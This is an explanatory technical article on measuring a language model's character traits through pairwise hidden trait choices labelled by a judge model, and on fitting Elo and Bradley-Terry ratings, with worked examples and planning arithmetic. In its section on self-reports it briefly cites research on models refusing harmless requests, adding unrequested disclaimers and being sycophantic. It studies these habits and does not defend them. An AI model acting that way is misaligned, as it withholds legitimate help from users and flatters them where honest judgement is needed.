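# Rating a Language Model's Character Traits from Pairwise Choices with Elo and Bradley-Terry

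## How hidden trait choices become a table of wins

Pairwise trait rating measures an AI language model's character, meaning how it tends to answer people, for example whether it is formal or casual, blunt or gentle, playful or dry. A researcher gives the model two single-word traits and tells it to adopt one without saying which. A second language model then reads the reply and names the trait it shows. After thousands of trials with different pairs, a statistical model converts the wins and losses into a score for each trait. The statistical methods are much older than language models. Chess organisations use the Elo system, designed by Arpad Elo, to rate players from their game results, and the closely related Bradley-Terry model ranks sports teams or consumer products from head-to-head comparisons.

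Companies that build AI assistants shape this character deliberately, in a stage called character training, and disclose little about how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the technique in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models into 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malevolent ones, and devised the trait test to see what the training had changed. Broadly, it strengthened the traits they wanted and weakened the opposing ones. In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), a co-author, compares the test to a tournament of thousands of match-ups in which the chosen trait wins.

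### A single trial

Each trial begins with a system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In the prompt, Maiya and colleagues tell the model that it is an AI system about to talk with a person, and that it must choose one of two traits, listed as Choice 1 and Choice 2, and answer in that style for the whole conversation. The model need not state or justify its choice, since they say doing so would be "jarring and confusing" for the other party. The researchers draw the two traits at random from a list of 144 adjectives, including methodical, supportive, poetic and arrogant.

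The tested model then receives a user message drawn at random, without regard to the traits, from WildChat, a public collection of real people's messages to a chatbot. Suppose the traits are methodical and poetic, and the message asks how to get moss off a roof. A reply in numbered steps, with the tools listed at the top, would count as methodical. A reply that describes the moss as green velvet creeping over the slates would count as poetic. A separate language model, the judge, reads the reply and decides which of the two traits the tested model picked. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air as the judge, at a low temperature that keeps its labels nearly repeatable. Each trial, from prompt to label, is called a trait choice, and it adds one win to the chosen trait and one loss to the other.

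The tested model must not say which trait it chose, so the judge has to infer the trait from the reply. If the model announced that it would be methodical, the judge could rely on the announcement, and the trial would measure only how the model describes itself. Each label therefore depends on both which trait the model picked and how recognisably it expressed that trait. If a model picks "poetic" and then writes three plain sentences about moss, poetic probably won't get the win.

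The judge's mistakes also affect the record. Suppose a model truly picks methodical over poetic 80% of the time, and the judge mislabels one reply in ten, whichever trait the model picked. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Random mistakes pull every pair towards an even split and make the model's preferences look weaker than they are. A judge biased towards particular traits does more harm because it can change their ranking. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model for these labels may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend using human raters and repeating the test with other judges. Circularity is a concern here because their judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the in-character replies on which they trained the small models, so the same model influenced both how the small models learned to be "loving" and which replies were labelled that way.

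Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, applied the same test and judge to nine models from different developers, with 10,256 trait choices each. They wanted the judge to be a base model, one without the later training that gives an assistant its manner, hoping it would have fewer leanings of its own. They did not test GLM models, because the judge was a GLM model and language-model judges tend to favour their own output, but they grant that some bias may remain. They also note that the judge saw only one reply per trial, although the prompt refers to a whole conversation, and that a model's manner can drift as a conversation goes on.

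Maiya and colleagues ran the experiment with three wordings of the key instruction to see how stable the results were. They told the model to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the trait that "feels most like you", or a trait "randomly". A model could reasonably answer the first two differently, because one is about what it aspires to and the other is about how it sees itself. A model that followed the random wording perfectly would split every pair evenly, and all its traits would end up with about the same rating. Any steady departure from an even split under that wording therefore points to something other than a considered preference: a habit of style, a bias towards the option listed first, or a bias in the judge.

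### Why not ask the model to describe itself

Maiya and colleagues did not ask the model to rate itself from 1 to 5 on traits such as "methodical", which would have taken only 144 questions, because the evidence that self-descriptions match behaviour was poor. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots with distinct personality designs and found that the chatbots' answers on personality scales correlated only weakly with the personality that human users perceived. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from studies of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling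 a model to be agreeable sharply raised its agreeableness score but barely changed its tendency to give in to users.

Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case against relying on models' self-descriptions. The older studies used questionnaires written for humans, whose concepts might not have suited language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided that problem by writing 300 items about habits peculiar to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their replies was still only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for several traits, higher self-ratings went with less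 of the matching behaviour.

The format of the question matters too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation between predictions and actual behaviour was 0.04 when the models gave direct estimates and 0.22 when they had to pick between two situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a comparison lets the model avoid stating an incriminating rate about itself, and that relative judgements may be easier. This is modest support for pairwise designs, and it is indirect because the models were still making statements about their behaviour, while the trait test observes a reply. Forced choices also prevent a model from giving itself full marks for every flattering adjective, as it can on a questionnaire, because "supportive" can win only if the other trait loses.

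A model's self-description can sometimes predict its behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about one specific behaviour and then tested that behaviour in the same conversation. The correlation averaged 0.40 across three tasks, about the same as in studies of people. Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing under the same conditions, and the link for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of one's own judgement) collapsed when the questions and the test took place in separate conversations. The traits on the list, such as "methodical" and "supportive", are similarly broad, so the case for replacing self-reports is strong for them.

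Maiya and colleagues borrow the term "revealed preference" from economics, where it means a preference inferred from what someone chooses rather than what they say. They took the idea partly from research on values by Chiu and colleagues (2025). *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes that research as measuring a model's stated values with abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and its revealed values from the actions it chose in 3,000 dilemmas. Each chosen action counted as a win for the values that supported it and a loss for the values behind the rejected action. The trait test falls between these two methods. The model writes an actual reply to a real person's message, but the system prompt offers it a choice of traits, which no ordinary user would do, and a trait that wins may seldom appear when the model isn't given that choice.

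The new test shares one weakness with self-reports. For a broad trait of helpful engagement, Contreras found that models' self-descriptions agreed with language-model judges at 0.53 but with human raters at only 0.18. The evidence for this difference is a single statistical test that barely reached significance, so it is suggestive at most. Still, it is a reason to check the judge's labels against human ones before drawing strong conclusions from a profile.

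### Win probability, odds and Elo points

The win probability of one trait against another is the chance that the model chooses the first when the two are paired. It is estimated as the share of choices between them that the first trait wins. For example, if the model chooses methodical over supportive in 30 of 45 choices, methodical's estimated win probability against supportive is 30/45, or about 0.67.

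The odds express the win probability p as a ratio of wins to losses, p / (1 − p), which here is 30 to 15, or 2 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here ln 2, or 0.69. Even odds have log-odds of zero. Swapping the two traits only changes the sign, so supportive has log-odds of −0.69 against methodical.

A win probability describes a pair of traits, but a profile requires one number for each trait. The Bradley-Terry model provides these numbers by assuming that every trait has a strength, and that the log-odds of choosing one trait over another equal the difference between their strengths. Traits with strengths of 1.5 and 0.8 differ by 0.7, so the odds of choosing the stronger one are about 2 to 1. Because only differences have meaning, the zero point is set by convention, and strengths of 11.5 and 10.8 would predict the same odds.

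Log-odds are awkward to read, so it is common to rescale them to the points familiar from chess. A rating is a strength in Elo points, on which a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

One unit of log-odds is therefore about 174 points. A few values cover most of what a reader needs.

| Win probability | Odds | Log-odds | Rating gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
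| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 0.89 | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 361 |
| 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 400 |

Each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points to the rating gap, whatever the starting odds. The change in win probability does depend on the starting odds. Going from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it by 17 percentage points, while going from 4:1 to 8:1 raises it by only 9. The odds equal 10 raised to the power of the rating gap divided by 400, and the win probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

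A model's trait profile is the full list of traits with their ratings for that model. Researchers usually add a constant to the ratings so that an average trait sits near 1000, as in the profiles of Maiya and colleagues. A rating of 1000 for "poetic" therefore places that trait near the middle of the list, but it doesn't measure how often the model is poetic in ordinary use.

### Four traits and 270 choices

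To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses invented data for four traits (methodical, supportive, poetic and arrogant), which form six pairs. The tested model makes 45 choices for each pair, 270 in all. Each row below shows how many times the model chose that row's trait over the trait in each column.

| Chosen trait | over methodical | over supportive | over poetic | over arrogant | Total wins |
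|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical | – | 30 | 36 | 40 | 106 |
| Supportive | 15 | – | 30 | 36 | 81 |
| Poetic | 9 | 15 | – | 30 | 54 |
| Arrogant | 5 | 9 | 15 | – | 29 |

Cells that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 45. For example, methodical beat poetic 36 times, so poetic beat methodical 9 times. The odds are 2 to 1 between neighbours in the list, 4 to 1 between traits two places apart, and 8 to 1 for methodical against arrogant. The numbers are deliberately tidy, and the fitted ratings will be evenly spaced, about 120 points apart.

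Every trial produces exactly one win, so the four totals add up to 270 for any model. Some trait would still rank highest even if every trait on the list were unpleasant.

A trait profile has to establish the order of the traits, how certain that order is, and whether a single order exists. The win totals of 106, 81, 54 and 29 rank the traits fairly only because every trait was paired with every other equally often. If supportive had been paired with arrogant 90 times and never with methodical, at the same win rates, it would have won 102 of its 135 trials instead of 81, even though the model hadn't changed. When pairs are drawn at random, some traits get easier opponents, and the ratings have to account for that.

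The more choices a figure is based on, the surer we can be of it. Methodical beat supportive in 30 of 45 choices, or odds of 2 to 1. Two wins in three would give the same odds, but would be much weaker evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least twice in three tosses half the time, but at least 30 times in 45 tosses less than 2% of the time.

Adding up wins always produces a ranking, so it is easy to overlook whether the model's preferences form a single order. If poetic instead beat methodical in 30 of their 45 comparisons, the model would prefer methodical to supportive, supportive to poetic, and poetic to methodical. No ranking can represent this cycle, yet the win totals would be 85, 81, 75 and 29, with methodical still first.

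## Choosing the traits, the pairs and the number of comparisons

Anyone planning a trait profile has to choose the traits, the pairs to offer the model and the number of comparisons, ideally before the first trial. These decisions affect both what the ratings mean and how precise they are.

### The trait list

Maiya and colleagues compiled 144 adjectives, including near-synonyms (methodical, systematic, structured), opposites (concise and verbose, optimistic and pessimistic) and traits that few developers would want (foolish, credulous, arrogant). They describe the list as a broad sample of interaction styles and don't claim it is complete.

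If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, adding traits to the list doesn't change the gaps between the existing traits' ratings. With the average set at 1000, the four traits of the running example have ratings of 1181 (methodical), 1060 (supportive), 940 (poetic) and 819 (arrogant). Suppose a researcher adds foolish and impatient, and the tested model chooses them as rarely as arrogant. The average trait is now weaker, so the four old ratings all rise by 60 points, to about 1241, 1120, 1000 and 880. Poetic moves from below average to average although the tested model hasn't changed, so a reader should rely on the gaps between ratings and not on their distance from 1000. Win percentages depend more heavily on which traits are listed. Poetic's share of wins would rise from 40% to 51% because it has two more easy opponents.

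Near-synonyms are just as harmless while the model fits. A perfect duplicate of poetic would get poetic's rating and leave every gap alone.

Adding a near-synonym can change the order of the other traits when no single ranking fits the choices. In the earlier cycle, poetic beats methodical, and the win totals are 85 for methodical, 81 for supportive and 75 for poetic. When every pair has the same number of choices, Bradley-Terry ratings follow the order of the win totals, so methodical leads supportive, here by about 17 points. Suppose we add metaphorical and the tested model treats it exactly like poetic. Supportive gains 30 wins against metaphorical, and methodical gains only 15. The totals become 111 for supportive, 100 for methodical, 98 and 97 for the two near-synonyms, and 44 for arrogant. Supportive now leads methodical by about 36 points, although no choice between the two has changed.

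The same thing can happen when the choices come from people. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of three groups of people, each with its own consistent ranking of options a, b and c. Pooling the groups produces a cycle: 64% choose a over b, 64% choose b over c, and 55% choose c over a. Option a has the highest average win rate, but adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews this problem for reward models, which AI developers train on people's choices between answers, and describes a weighted fit that stays stable when near-duplicates are added.

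In a long list the effect may be small. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two AI models, many of them closely related. Correcting for these relationships moved ratings by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. In a different release of the data, a correction based on how similar the models' answers were moved some models by up to 21 points. Methodical has perhaps half a dozen closely related traits among its 143 opponents, so shifts of a similar size seem plausible for traits, though nobody appears to have measured them.

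Choices between opposite traits may be more lopsided than the traits' other results would predict. A reply can be both formal and curious, in which case the judge has to pick one, but it can hardly be both concise and verbose. If a model splits every pair evenly except that it chooses concise over verbose eight times in nine, the odds for that pair alone correspond to a gap of 361 points. Ratings fitted to all the pairs put concise about 140 points ahead in a list of four traits, but only about 4 points ahead in a list of 144. Because a rating summarises a trait's results against the whole list, one lopsided pair has little effect on it when the list is long. A researcher who cares about a particular pair of opposites should test that pair directly.

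Including too many unattractive traits can also distort the gaps between ratings when the fit is poor. If supportive nearly always beats the unattractive traits while methodical only usually does, each extra unattractive trait raises supportive's rating relative to methodical's. Some are still worth including, because training can make a model choose them more often. Maiya and colleagues' models, for example, chose argumentative more often after training on the malevolent persona. But a few are enough, because all nine of Krishna and colleagues' models placed foolish and sycophantic among the bottom 15 traits, and a dozen similar traits would show little about how ordinary assistants differ. The models disagreed most about the traits ranked 51 to 100, such as poetic, contemplative and playful.

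A sensible list has roughly one word for each style of interest, both ends of any contrast that matters, and a few unattractive traits. One or two pairs of near-synonyms, such as "methodical" and "systematic", are a useful check because both words should get nearly the same rating. The list should stay the same for every model in the study.

### Which pairs to compare

A list of 144 traits has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. The researcher can compare every pair equally often, draw pairs at random, or choose each next pair based on the results so far (adaptive selection).

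Random drawing is simple but leaves some pairs uncompared. In 10,256 random draws, about 3,800 pairs never come up, and others come up several times. Even 25,000 draws miss about 900 pairs. The traits can still be rated despite these gaps because the Bradley-Terry model links them through shared opponents. If methodical has been compared with supportive, and supportive with poetic, the two results together give indirect evidence of how methodical compares with poetic.

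Traits can be ranked on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links them all. The comparison graph shows these links, with a dot for each trait and a line between any two that have been compared. If the only pairs compared are methodical with supportive and poetic with arrogant, the graph has two separate pieces. Adding 500 points to both traits in one piece would fit the choices equally well, so the ratings can't show whether methodical ranks above poetic. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021) note in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* that a large random graph is almost certain to be connected once the average item has been compared with more than log n others, where n is the number of items. For 144 traits that is about five opponents, which any serious random design easily exceeds.

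Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting ratings exist only if a chain of wins leads from every trait to every other (cited in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). If arrogant loses every comparison, no chain starts from it, and the fit pushes its rating down without limit. A trait that wins one time in 20 has a 36% chance of losing its first 20 comparisons, but less than a 0.1% chance of losing all of 142.

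Precision also depends on how the comparisons are spread across pairs. Han, Luo and Xu treat each comparison as an electrical wire and show that the error in the gap between two items depends largely on the resistance between them. Many short, parallel routes between two items lower the resistance and therefore the error. Suppose the four traits are evenly matched and there are 270 choices in total. With 45 choices for each of the six pairs, the resistance between any two traits is 1/90. With 90 choices for each link of a chain (methodical with supportive, supportive with poetic, poetic with arrogant), the resistance is still 1/90 between neighbours but 3/90 between methodical and arrogant. The error in the gap between those two is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as when all six pairs are compared.

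Adaptive selection is meant to pick pairs whose results are hard to predict, because those choices give the most information about the gap between two traits' ratings. The usual measure of this information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one trait wins. It is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.16 at odds of 4 to 1 and 0.10 at 8 to 1.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used this idea to rate 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, by asking language models which of two they would prefer. They start with a random set of pairs in which every event appears equally often, and fit a model closely related to Bradley-Terry to the answers. From the pairs not yet asked, they select those whose events have similar fitted values and few comparisons so far, ask the language model about a batch of them, refit and repeat. If too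 few pairs meet both criteria, the procedure loosens the criteria, and then fills the batch with random pairs. The researchers report higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of queries, but they give no figure for the gain in the appendix that describes the procedure.

Other studies have used similar schedules. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether implanting new beliefs in a model made its preferences less coherent. They ran 12,500 adaptive comparisons over 500 items, in five rounds with five partners per item, which covers at most about a tenth of the 124,750 possible pairs. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) used 1,717 comparisons to rate 229 moral and immoral acts. Its schedule favoured acts with close ratings or few comparisons so far, and pairs from different areas of morality. Between 16%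 and 20% of the comparisons repeated an earlier pair.

Choosing evenly matched pairs can help only modestly with a trait profile. If p(1 − p) already averages 0.2 under random pairing, a schedule that made every pair perfectly even would save only a fifth of the choices. It could save a much larger share when the options are events as unequal as a kayak and an asteroid strike. A schedule that matches only close neighbours also comes to resemble the chain in the example above, with large errors in the estimated differences between distant traits.

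Adaptive methods have had mixed results in experiments. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tested a new adaptive method that usually beat uniform sampling. But three existing methods that seek informative pairs did poorly with the Bradley-Terry model in the simpler simulations, sometimes worse than uniform sampling. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studied the ranking of school essays by pairwise judgement. In its simulations, choosing the pair with the most uncertain result worked best at low and moderate noise, while a different rule did better at the highest noise. The paper also cites Bramley's earlier warning that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability scores of such rankings.

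The most serious objection to adaptive selection is that it can change the ranking. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, an ordinary fit gives more influence to the pairs that come up more often. Two schedules can then produce different rankings of the same preferences, however much data they collect. In the four-trait cycle, for example, methodical ranks first with 45 choices per pair. Doubling the choices between methodical and poetic, at the same win rate, drops methodical to third and puts poetic first.

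Sargent and colleagues correct for this by weighting each choice by one over the probability that the schedule would select its pair. In the cycle, each choice between methodical and poetic would count half, which restores the original order. To use this correction, the researcher has to record those probabilities throughout and give every pair some chance of being selected.

Scheduling all pairs equally avoids the problem, and drawing pairs at random avoids it on average, but neither guarantees the right order. According to *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025), uniform pairing recovers the true order under strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as both of those rates. If the preferences contain no cycles but don't meet this condition, the order may still be wrong.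 Uniform pairing is still the better default for a profile, because it gives every study with the same list of traits the same target.

### Both orders and many messages

Some models tend to choose whichever option is in a particular position. Mazeika and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. They conclude that a model picks a fixed position when it is indifferent. In support, they report that averaging over both orders made the fitted values much better at predicting held-out answers.

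If a model has no preference between methodical and systematic but always takes Choice 1, and methodical is listed first in 30 of 45 trials, methodical wins 30 times and gets a false lead of 120 points. Showing both orders equally often gives an even split. But if the habit also affects pairs where the model has a real preference, that preference will still look weaker than it is. With balanced orders, a model that prefers methodical 80% of the time, but takes Choice 1 regardless in 30% of trials, would have a recorded share of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Position bias can also create apparent cycles if the order is unbalanced.

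For 144 traits, showing every pair once in each order takes 20,592 choices, fewer than the 25,000 that Maiya and colleagues collected. A researcher who can collect only fewer choices can randomise the order in each trial and make sure that every trait appears first about half the time.

User messages also need to be chosen carefully. A request for help with a spreadsheet favours "methodical" and a request for a wedding toast favours "poetic", so the result for a pair tested on only a few messages will partly reflect those messages. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* provides evidence of such effects among AI models. The win shares of closely related models were correlated across prompts at 0.25 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The win shares of near-synonymous traits may well be correlated in the same way.

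Repeating a message also adds less information than using a new one. If a researcher uses each message k times for a pair, and choices on the same message correlate at r, then n choices give only as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With five messages used nine times each and a correlation of 0.3, 45 choices give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Drawing a new message for every trial, as Maiya and colleagues did, works well when each pair comes up only once or twice. When each pair comes up many times, it works better to use one large set of messages for all pairs, with each message appearing once per pair and half the messages presenting the pair in each order.

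### How many choices a rating needs

A short calculation shows how precise the ratings can be before any comparisons are collected. It gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimated rating and the value that unlimited data would produce.

If we treat the strengths of a trait's opponents as known, and the trait wins a given comparison with probability p, the result has a variance of p(1 − p). Over m comparisons, the trait's total number of wins has a variance of mv, where v is the average of p(1 − p) over those comparisons. The total therefore typically differs from the expected number by √(mv).

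The fit sets the trait's strength so that the expected number of wins equals the observed number. Raising the strength by a small amount raises each win probability by p(1 − p) times that amount, so the expected number of wins rises by mv per unit of strength. A surplus of √(mv) lucky wins therefore raises the estimated strength by √(mv) / mv, or 1/√(mv). One unit of strength is about 174 Elo points, which gives the planning rule:

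standard error ≈ 174 / √(m × v)

Gao and colleagues proved that the approximation behind this rule holds for large sets of items, even when each item meets only a small share of the others. In a small set, the opponents' errors matter more, and the full error calculation includes them. In the four-trait example, methodical has 135 comparisons with an average p(1 − p) of 0.16, so the rule gives about 37 points.

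Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, the smallest possible error is 174 / √(m/4), or 348 / √m. Each choice involves two traits, so 25,000 choices among 144 traits give each trait about 347 comparisons and an error of at least 19 points. The 10,256 choices that Krishna and colleagues collected per model give each trait about 142 comparisons and an error of at least 29 points. The table also shows the error when v is 0.2, which allows for some lopsided pairs, and the smallest gap between two traits that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

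| Choices (144 traits) | Per pair | Per trait | Error, v = 0.25 | Error, v = 0.2 | Smallest significant gap, v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,256 | 1.0 | 142 | 29 | 33 | 81 |
| 20,592 | 2.0 | 286 | 21 | 23 | 57 |
| 25,000 | 2.4 | 347 | 19 | 21 | 52 |
| 55,000 | 5.3 | 764 | 13 | 14 | 35 |

The last column follows from the errors of both traits. To separate two traits, the gap between their ratings has to exceed 1.96 times the gap's error, which is √2 times the error of a single rating. For a gap of 50 points, each rating therefore needs an error of no more than 50 / (1.96 × √2), or 18 points. That takes about 372 comparisons per trait and about 27,000 choices in all. At a gap of 50 points, the model chooses the stronger trait 57% of the time.

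With 27,000 choices, if the true gap is exactly 50 points, the estimate will still fall below the threshold about half the time. The study needs about 55,000 choices for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the judge mislabels one reply in ten at random, each choice between a closely matched pair yields only 64% as much information, so the study needs about 42,000 choices to match the precision of 27,000 without errors.

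Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, halving it takes four times as many choices. Shortening the list of traits is often more efficient. With 72 traits instead of 144, the same 25,000 choices give twice as many comparisons per trait and reduce the minimum error from 19 points to 13.

Some fields use far less data. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a review of 101 sets of educational judgements, which suggested that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for a reliable scale. By the planning rule, ten comparisons leave an error of at least 110 points. That can be acceptable when essays range from very weak to excellent, but it is too large to distinguish traits that differ by 50 points. The 15 comparisons per act in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* imply an error of at least 90 points.

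Nutter and colleagues averaged 50 comparisons per item. Under the rule, their error would be at least 49 points, but this is an overestimate because they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which carries more information than a single win or loss. The trait test can't use this method because each trial yields only the judge's label.

### A broad run and a dense run

A trait's rating can be fairly precise even if each pair comes up only twice, because it pools results against 143 opponents. Estimating the win probability for one particular pair takes many more choices. For an evenly matched pair with n choices, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so a margin of 0.1 requires about 96 choices. Reaching that margin for all 10,296 pairs would require nearly a million replies, each labeled by the judge. A list of 20 traits has only 190 pairs and would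 require 18,240 replies.

Testing for cycles depends on this kind of repetition, because cycles often appear by chance when there is only one choice per pair. A model that chooses at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three traits, and a model with a consistent ranking still produces some. In the original four-trait example, methodical beats supportive with probability 2/3, supportive beats poetic with probability 2/3, and methodical beats poetic with probability 0.8. These probabilities fit a single ranking perfectly, yet one choice per pair produces a cycle 18% of the time. With 96 choices per pair, the majority choices would almost never form a cycle.

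Rating the traits and checking the preferences for cycles call for separate runs. A broad run provides the ratings by comparing every pair of traits once in each order, which takes 20,592 choices for 144 traits. A dense run checks for cycles by comparing every pair among about 20 of those traits 96 times, 48 in each order. Together, the two runs need about 39,000 choices.

The 20 traits should include some opposites, traits of different kinds, and several with similar ratings, since a cycle is more likely among closely matched traits. The middle of the list, where Krishna and colleagues found the most disagreement between models, is a good place to find candidates. It is fine to choose traits because the broad run showed signs of a cycle among them, provided that only the new choices count as evidence for it.

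The researcher should also fit the two runs separately. In a combined fit, the 190 densely tested pairs would carry about 50 times the weight of the others, the distortion that Sargent and colleagues describe. With separate fits, the researcher can compare the rating gaps among the 20 traits, each of which faced 143 opponents in one run and only 19 in the other. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gaps should agree within their errors. If they don't, the ratings depend on which other traits are on the list.

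## Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the choices

The Bradley-Terry model turns a table of wins into ratings by finding the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Ernst Zermelo published the method in the 1920s to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952.

### The model and its likelihood

If traits i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that the tested model chooses i over j is

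P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The algebra is simpler with worths. A trait's worth is πᵢ = e^sᵢ, which gives

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A trait with a worth of 8 therefore beats a trait with a worth of 2 in eight choices out of ten. Doubling every worth leaves these odds unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between worths.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the arguments for this formula. One is that odds should multiply along a chain. If methodical beats supportive at 2 to 1, and supportive beats poetic at 2 to 1, then methodical should beat poetic at 4 to 1. Another is that, of all the sets of win probabilities that would reproduce the same win totals, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they require the fewest assumptions beyond the totals.

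The likelihood is the probability of the whole set of choices for given strengths. If the choices are independent, it is the product of their separate probabilities. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln(πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times the tested model chose i over j, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. For the 270 choices in the four-trait example, equal worths give a log-likelihood of 270 × ln 0.5, or −187.1. Worths of 8 for methodical, 4 for supportive, 2 for poetic and 1 for arrogant give −146.7, which makes the recorded choices about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as they are under equal worths. Multiplying all four worths by the same positive number leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, and any other change lowers it.

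Any logistic regression program can fit the ratings. Each choice becomes a row with one column per trait, holding +1 for the trait listed first, −1 for the trait listed second and 0 for the others. The outcome is 1 if the tested model chose the first trait and 0 if it chose the second. The regression has no intercept, and its coefficients are the strengths. Because the predicted choices depend only on differences between strengths, the researcher fixes one strength at zero and shifts them all by the same amount afterwards.

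### Expected wins equal observed wins

At the best fit, a small change in any trait's strength leaves the log-likelihood level. If trait i had a probability p of winning a choice, raising sᵢ slightly changes the log-likelihood at a rate of 1 − p if the trait won and −p if it lost. Adding these up over all of trait i's choices gives its observed wins minus its expected wins. The slope is zero when the two are equal:

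Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of choices between i and j. With worths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, methodical should win 45 × (2/3 + 4/5 + 8/9) = 30 + 36 + 40 = 106 times, which is its actual total. The same check gives 81 for supportive, 54 for poetic and 29 for arrogant.

To turn the worths into ratings, we take their natural logarithms (2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0), subtract the average of 1.04, multiply by 173.7 and add 1000.

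| Trait | Worth | Strength (average 0) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical | 8 | 1.04 | 1181 |
| Supportive | 4 | 0.35 | 1060 |
| Poetic | 2 | −0.35 | 940 |
| Arrogant | 1 | −1.04 | 819 |

Because of this condition, the fit also accounts for easy opponents. Suppose again that supportive faces arrogant 90 times and never faces methodical. Supportive now has 102 wins and methodical only 76, but with a worth of 4, supportive is expected to win 45 × 2/3 + 90 × 4/5 = 102 times. The same four worths still satisfy the condition, so the ratings don't change.

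The fit uses only the schedule of pairs and each trait's total number of wins, so it can't detect a cycle. In the cyclic version of the example, each of the three winning scores is 30 to 15. If each were 23 to 22, the win totals and the ratings would stay the same. In both cases the fitted probability that methodical beats poetic is 56%, although with the 30 to 15 scores methodical won only a third of those choices. To find such a discrepancy, a researcher has to compare the fitted probability with the actual result for each pair.

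The fitting condition also explains why the ratings follow the order of the win totals when every pair has the same number of choices. Give each trait n imaginary choices against itself, where n is the number of choices per pair, and count half of them as wins. The expected wins of a trait with strength s are then

f(s) = n × Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^−(s − sⱼ))

with the sum taken over the whole list. This is the same function for every trait, and it always increases with s. At the best fit it equals the trait's observed wins plus n/2, so a trait with more wins must have a higher strength. The argument never assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true.

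*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* proves a version of this theorem for unlimited data with randomly drawn pairs. The result also holds if some traits come up more often than others, as long as the two traits in a pair are drawn independently. The win rate in the theorem is then an average over opponents, weighted by how often each one is drawn.

Under other schedules, the fitted order can be badly wrong. The same paper gives an example with five players whose true order satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The only matches are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 5 against 3. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of matches, but they never meet. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of matches, while player 2 beats player 4 in only 70%. Because players 4 and 5 are almost even, the fit puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2, even with unlimited data.

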